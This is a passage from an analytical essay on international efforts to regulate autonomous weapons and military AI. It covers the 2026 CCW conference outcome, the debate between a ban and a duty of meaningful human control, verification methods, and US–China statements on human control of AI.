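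| Friday night | A plain protocol; then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol"; then one with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty dropped their demand that it be binding during Friday night, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still refused. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone from the text by 3:30 a.m., and the conference ended shortly before 5 a.m.

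The members now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and they have not decided whether it will be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the outcome as progress, while the Guardian called it a collapse.

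The new mandate is a small step forward from the 2023 one, but the conference failed to deliver what most states wanted on Monday. States are now supposed to produce an instrument rather than only its elements. But they could meet the mandate with a political declaration, and any member can still block a protocol. Reaching Critical Will had complained that the 2023 wording gave "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations", and the same complaint is fair here.

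### How much support there is now

During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a new count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is about 51 per cent of the UN's members, well above the third that Rosert and Sauer were looking for.

The 30 states counted in 2020 had endorsed the Campaign's call for a ban, while the 98 support a binding instrument, which could regulate some weapons and prohibit others. A government can support such an instrument and still insist that it come from the CCW, so the figure does not show how many would attend a conference elsewhere. The Campaign compiles the count itself and has an interest in a high number, but the Guardian similarly reported that more than 100 states were pressing for new law.

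Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a larger figure, from a General Assembly committee vote in October 2026. Such resolutions are not binding, and governments can vote for them without supporting a treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the previous year's resolution, which 156 states supported, only called on CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation". At least 65 of the 163 states are not on the Campaign's list of treaty supporters. The vote is therefore good evidence that most governments want the work to continue, but much weaker evidence that they want a binding treaty.

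The make-up of the coalition has changed more clearly than its size. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer complained that states of the Global South had failed to ally with Western ones. The seven proposers of 2026 include three EU members and New Zealand alongside Brazil, Mexico and Panama. By the standards Rosert and Sauer set in 2020, the case for leaving the CCW is now much stronger. But the seven have shared the leadership, and no government has yet done what Canada and Norway did and invited others to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW.

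### Strategy or interests

A simpler explanation of the stalemate is that Russia and the United States are developing these weapons, expect them to be militarily useful and do not want to give them up. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent and notes that all three are large arms producers. If so, a better message or a better type of rule would have made no difference, as Crootof's list of conditions for a successful ban also suggests.

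The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described rules on military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media. Everyone would be better off if all sides held back, but each side gains by arming, whatever the others do. If he is right, governments need a way to check that their rivals are complying, and changing the campaign's message does not provide one.

Events since 2020 support this explanation, at least for the states with a veto. The number of supporters has more than tripled and campaigners talk about dignity much more, yet Russia and the United States still oppose a binding treaty. Campaigning may have helped to recruit the new supporters, though the war in Ukraine also gave governments reasons to worry about these weapons. Rosert and Sauer begin from research showing that campaigns can secure agreements against the interests of militarily advanced powers. The landmine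 treaty was such an agreement, but campaigners obtained it by leaving the CCW and letting those powers stay out of the treaty, which fits poorly with Rosert and Sauer's recommendation to stay in the CCW.

Interests explain only part of what happened in November. Russia spent the first part of the conference on a dispute with the European Union over Ukraine, in which the United States took the other side. Deciding by consensus also makes it hard to tell how firmly each opponent holds its position. Once Russia had refused, the Americans didn't have to decide whether they would block a treaty alone. In 1995 they had reversed their position on blinding lasers within months, although they gave up little by doing so. The United States might give way under pressure if it were isolated, but the 2026 conference did not test this.

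### A treaty without the military powers

Some campaigners have already given up on the CCW. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the mine and cluster munition treaties. Afterwards, Løvold concluded that states would have to pursue rules elsewhere, but he named no government that had offered to hold the talks.

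A treaty negotiated outside the UN weapons convention could contain clear prohibitions, because no opponent could strike them out. It might also influence states that refused to sign. Rosert and Sauer themselves credit the landmine treaty with almost ending the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and they cite research finding that it also affected how governments outside it behaved.

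The mine ban's influence on states outside the treaty would be harder to reproduce for autonomous weapons. It depends on shame, and outsiders can shame a government only if they can see what it has done. A mine in a field is evidence that the weapon was used, but after a drone strike, an army outside the treaty could claim that a human operator had chosen the target.

The recent withdrawals are a further warning. Besides the five states that left the landmine treaty, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty, in March 2025. These are few compared with the more than 160 states that had joined the landmine treaty, but the pressure to leave could be stronger with autonomous weapons. If these weapons let an army react faster than its enemy, a government may fear losing battles without them. Giving them up would then be a greater sacrifice than giving up mines was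 for most of the states that signed in 1997.

A treaty among willing states would therefore probably do little to restrain Russia or the United States at first. It could still stop many other governments from buying such weapons and set out a rule that the larger powers could accept later if their interests changed. If states wait for the CCW, armies will have bought more of these weapons by 2028 and will be less willing to give them up.

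Rosert and Sauer say little about a third possibility, the General Assembly, which is inside the UN but decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, where a large majority adopted it within days. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have no finished text, but they could ask the Assembly to open negotiations, which would let the military powers take part without giving them a veto. They would first have to persuade some of the governments that voted for the October resolution but have not endorsed a treaty.

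## Regulating a function instead of a weapon, and what follows for arms control of AI

Rosert and Sauer stress that autonomy is a function, unlike a landmine, which people can find, count and destroy. Autonomy varies by degree and by task. A drone that follows satellite navigation from one point to the next has automated part of the search for a target, but it becomes an autonomous weapon only when software performs both critical functions, selecting and engaging targets. The same drone may meet that definition on one mission and not on the next.

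In a military network, a sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may class it as a target, and a third machine may fire. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, cites the lawyer Maya Brehm's observation that it is then unclear where an autonomous weapon "begins and ends". Rosert and Sauer doubt that campaigners can stigmatise such a loosely defined category.

### One drone under two rules

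Suppose an army owns a thousand drones, each with a camera, an explosive charge and a radio link to a pilot. A software update adds a second mode, in which each drone searches an assigned area and attacks anything it classifies as a tank.

A treaty that bans autonomous weapons as a category has to settle whether it covers these drones. A ban on every weapon that could select its own targets would cover them even before the update, because they lack only software. Few armies would accept that. If the ban covers only drones with the second mode installed, the army can keep its fleet, store the update and install it when a war begins. Inspectors would see the same aircraft before and after the installation. Sauer recognised this in 2016, when he wrote that full autonomy would eventually come down to "merely flipping a software switch".

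Under a positive obligation to keep meaningful human control, the drones are legal, but the army has to control how it uses them. A pilot who studies the video and chooses a tank clearly meets the duty. If the software picks the target, compliance depends on the size of the area, the length of the flight, what else the software might mistake for a tank, and whether someone can recall the drone. A ten-minute flight over an empty desert might comply, but a day-long flight over a town would not. The duty also affects design, because an army might never be able to lawfully use a drone that nobody can recall.

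A duty to keep weapons under human control makes a perfect definition of autonomous weapons less important, but it doesn't make cheating easier to detect. Inspectors can watch a government destroy its mines in peacetime, but they would have to judge human control attack by attack, mostly from records that the attacker holds.

Rosert and Sauer also overstate how much a ban depends on recognisable hardware. The ban on blinding lasers depends on a laser's intended purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, so a waterworks may use chlorine that would be illegal in a shell. Governments can therefore ban a purpose or a practice, as a ban on weapons that target people would do. The chemical treaty is easier to verify than a treaty on autonomy would be, because inspectors can measure quantities and visit factories, whereas an army can hide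 a targeting program on a memory card.

### From a ban to a duty

Sauer's position changed after 2016. That year he wanted a comprehensive, verifiable ban, which he considered the best solution "as long as no one possesses" the weapons. He treated existing defences such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, as merely automatic. He described human control and a ban as "two sides of the same coin".

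The 2021 article accepts that comparison but argues that the two sides are different approaches to the issue. Sauer now avoids the word "ban" and thinks the attempt to define a class of autonomous weapons was misconceived from the start. He also drops the distinction between automatic and autonomous machines, because engineers have no agreed boundary between them. The Phalanx then counts as a weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, so armies have had such weapons for decades and the main condition for his earlier ban no longer holds. *An Ethical Mine Field?* (Sauer 2024) calls a blanket ban on the category "impossible".

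Sauer's earlier view had a logical basis, because a rule that every use of force needs human control also forbids using a weapon without it. In practice, an accuser relying on a ban must first prove that the weapon belongs to the banned category, while a well-drafted duty of human control could require the army to show who controlled the attack and how.

The duty is much harder to campaign for, though. Rosert and Sauer admit that "ban killer robots" at least sounds straightforward. "Codify meaningful human control" is abstract, and nobody has managed to define its most important word, "meaningful", for all cases.

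### What counts as control

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. A minimum standard can be set for control in design, but control in use has to depend on the case, as two of Sauer's examples show. A frigate at sea may briefly switch its defences to an autonomous mode that fires only at incoming anti-ship missiles. Sauer considers this to be under human control, because people designed the system for that task and chose when to use it. For a tank in a city, he would require a person who understands the situation to trigger every shot.

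In 2024 Sauer reduced the idea to three tests. The operator must be able to foresee what the weapon will do after activation, must be able to take back control at any point, and must be answerable for the result. He applied them to the PARM, a German anti-tank mine from the Cold War that fires from the roadside when a vehicle presses on a fibre-optic cable. A car normally doesn't press hard enough, but a heavy lorry with a stone in its tyre might. Sauer imagines a successor that also checks the target's shape, heat and sound, and that soldiers can switch off by radio. Its users would have more control over it than over the original, even though it would select targets with more sophisticated software.

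The example shows why degrees of autonomy are a poor measure of danger, and how much a general duty leaves undecided. Sauer asks whether the acceptable rate of mistaken detonations is one in a million or one in ten million, and what the mine should do if an enemy cuts the radio link. He expects different armies to answer differently, so two governments could accept the same treaty and field quite different weapons.

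Armies may also settle the meaning of control before diplomats do. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that norms emerge from how armed forces develop and operate weapons as well as from debate. If operators usually have a few seconds to veto a machine's choice, that can become the accepted standard. A later treaty might then turn existing practice into law instead of improving it. This is a serious problem for Rosert and Sauer, who cite the article, because what their proposed duty requires depends on the judgements that practice shapes. A ban on targeting people would be less exposed to this problem because its main term is easier to apply.

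Checking compliance would need new methods under either rule. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that armies record each attack, including who authorised it, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. Investigators could later ask for the record and check it against the code. This would reveal later tampering without exposing military secrets in advance, but it wouldn't reveal a record that was false when the army made it, or an attack that the army never logged. Wreckage can sometimes provide the missing evidence, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, though it can show what software a drone carried more easily than whether a person overseas approved the target.

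### The experts' report of September 2026

The Campaign began moving towards a positive obligation before Rosert and Sauer published their advice. Its 2019 paper on the key elements of a treaty combined a general duty to keep meaningful human control with prohibitions on the most objectionable systems and further duties for the rest. Rosert and Sauer welcomed this paper, so their proposal to replace the ban partly supported a change already under way.

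Many later proposals have the same mixed structure. In 2023, Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 prohibiting weapons that function without human control or oversight and can't comply with humanitarian law, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the others. These proposals don't ban autonomy in general, which is too broad, but they keep the word "prohibition" for the uses that worry people most. They handle the drone problem better than a ban or a duty would alone.

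The Group of Governmental Experts also adopted a functional definition. Its report of 4 September 2026 describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The definition mentions no type of hardware, such as missiles or drones, and Rosert and Sauer could reasonably read this as agreement with their main technical point.

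The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* referred to a "functionally integrated combination", while the final report refers to components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari uses an example to explain how the meaning may have changed. A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station isn't functionally integrated. It might still count as operating together with the battery. The chair said that the two versions meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

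The word "capable" also widens the definition, which would seem to cover a drone with an autonomous mode even while a pilot is flying it. It again raises the question of whether the drone was already "capable" before the software update. Read literally, the reference to loss of life could exclude a weapon that only wounds people or destroys equipment.

The states agreed to much less on human control itself. The chair's June draft had required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how these weapons operate, but the final report dropped this requirement, according to a comparison in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording and reconstructing what a system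 received, produced and did. Turkey said that nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for anything absolute.

States also deleted from the draft a ban on using autonomous weapons when the user can't anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires. Israel argued that the law only requires commanders to make a reasonable estimate from the information they have. That is a fair description of the legal standard for many attacks, but a commander who chooses an unpredictable weapon has created part of the uncertainty, and the deleted sentence dealt with that choice. The United States considered the sentence redundant. Austria answered that it had been in the draft for a long time without objection.

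The text also lost a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself and a rule against substantial changes to its targets or mission without human approval. Delegates argued over word order too. Portugal and Pakistan wanted "human judgement and control" because "control and human judgement" might allow control by a machine. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the United States and others had the reference to human control removed.

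The deleted provisions covered tests that Sauer considers essential. Predictability is close to his foreseeability, traceability appears in both lists, and the rule on mission changes protected the operator's authority over the weapon. In August the ICRC had called the predictability requirement and the ban on unpredictable effects essential and urged states to keep them. It also regretted that the draft no longer limited these weapons to targets that are military by nature. It gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day, which may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon attacks it.

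Campaigners still defended the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concedes that it doesn't fully reflect the progress states had made, but calls it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That position was sensible before a conference that might have ended with nothing, but it doesn't make the report good evidence for a positive obligation. Rosert and Sauer hoped that a duty would avoid arguments over definitions, but in September governments argued over how to define control.

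### How far the argument applies to AI

Rosert and Sauer regard AI as a powerful but not a necessary way to make weapons autonomous, since air defences have engaged targets without it for decades. A treaty on autonomy would therefore cover some weapons that do not use AI and miss many military uses of AI, such as software that analyses intelligence or plans supplies. Rosert and Sauer do not propose a general theory of AI arms control.

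Matthijs Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), drew on nuclear history to argue that states can slow or redirect races for "strategically appealing technologies". He is much less hopeful about human control. In complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another, small faults can combine before anyone understands them, causing what sociologists call "normal accidents". An operator may have full authority to stop such a system and still act too late. If so, promises of meaningful human control offer little protection against accidents, even if they help preserve responsibility or dignity.

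In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) consider a ban on all military AI infeasible but think governments could restrict particular uses. They see verification as a central obstacle and suggest ways to address it, including intrusive inspections, limits on a weapon's physical features, rules about observable behaviour, and controls on computing hardware. A rule about behaviour might, for example, keep armed drones a certain distance from a border. Outsiders could check compliance without reading any code, which makes such a rule more practical than a general duty of control, though it would cover far less.

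The problem of general-purpose technology applies to AI almost unchanged. The same model can help a company write software and an army choose targets, so a ban on "military AI" as a category would face the drone problem on a larger scale. Rules about how AI is used look more promising. For example, governments could require a human decision before any nuclear launch, regardless of which programs provide advice.

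Governments also see AI, like autonomous weapons, as highly valuable, which may be a bigger obstacle to regulating it. Armies expect autonomy to speed up operations across the whole battlefield, and Sauer thinks this makes autonomy harder to give up than mines or blinding lasers. The most capable AI models could bring commercial profit as well as military power, so a government that limits them gives up more. But governments accepted limits on nuclear weapons, which they also valued highly, because they feared an unrestrained rival or an accident. Sauer thinks the great powers have a similar interest in preventing wars that escalate at machine speed. This suggests that negotiations between rivals may be a better precedent for AI than a humanitarian campaign, though Rosert and Sauer do not claim this.

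The comparison between AI and autonomous weapons partly fails because training a large model is harder to hide than targeting software. A targeting program can run on a small computer inside a drone, but training the most capable general models takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. A treaty could count these chips and inspect the buildings. Sauer contrasts autonomy with nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for counting weapons. Counting is a poor way to limit autonomy in drones, but it could help to limit the training of large models.

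*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states might check compliance when AI development or deployment uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent methods, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. If a state defeated one method, another might still catch it. But engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these tools, so they are closer to a research programme than to a system negotiators could adopt now.

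By counting chips, inspectors would also learn how much computing power a state has, but not how the state uses it. Better training methods could let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, so negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit. A trained model is a file that people can copy or steal. Sauer makes the same point about weapon software, which spreads at almost no cost. Limits on computing power could therefore slow the creation of the most capable models but would do little to control how armies use existing ones. Governments would still need rules about use, which are hard to verify.

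### What Washington and Beijing said in Shenzhen

The United States and China moved towards such a rule when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

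The Chinese phrase resembles the loosest form of the positive obligation that Rosert and Sauer want, since it sets no minimum for control and provides no way to check compliance. Bessent's version is more specific about military decisions, but being "involved" could mean approving every target or only switching a system on. Neither version would settle whether an army may use the drone's second mode over a town.

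In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its published summary of their meeting. The claim from Shenzhen covers far more decisions and has less written evidence to support it. It is also hard to reconcile with American conduct in Geneva two months earlier, if the United States did help to remove human control from the experts' report. The United States may be more willing to accept a general principle with one powerful rival than detailed rules with 127 other states. But neither government can hold the other to what they agreed until they write it down.
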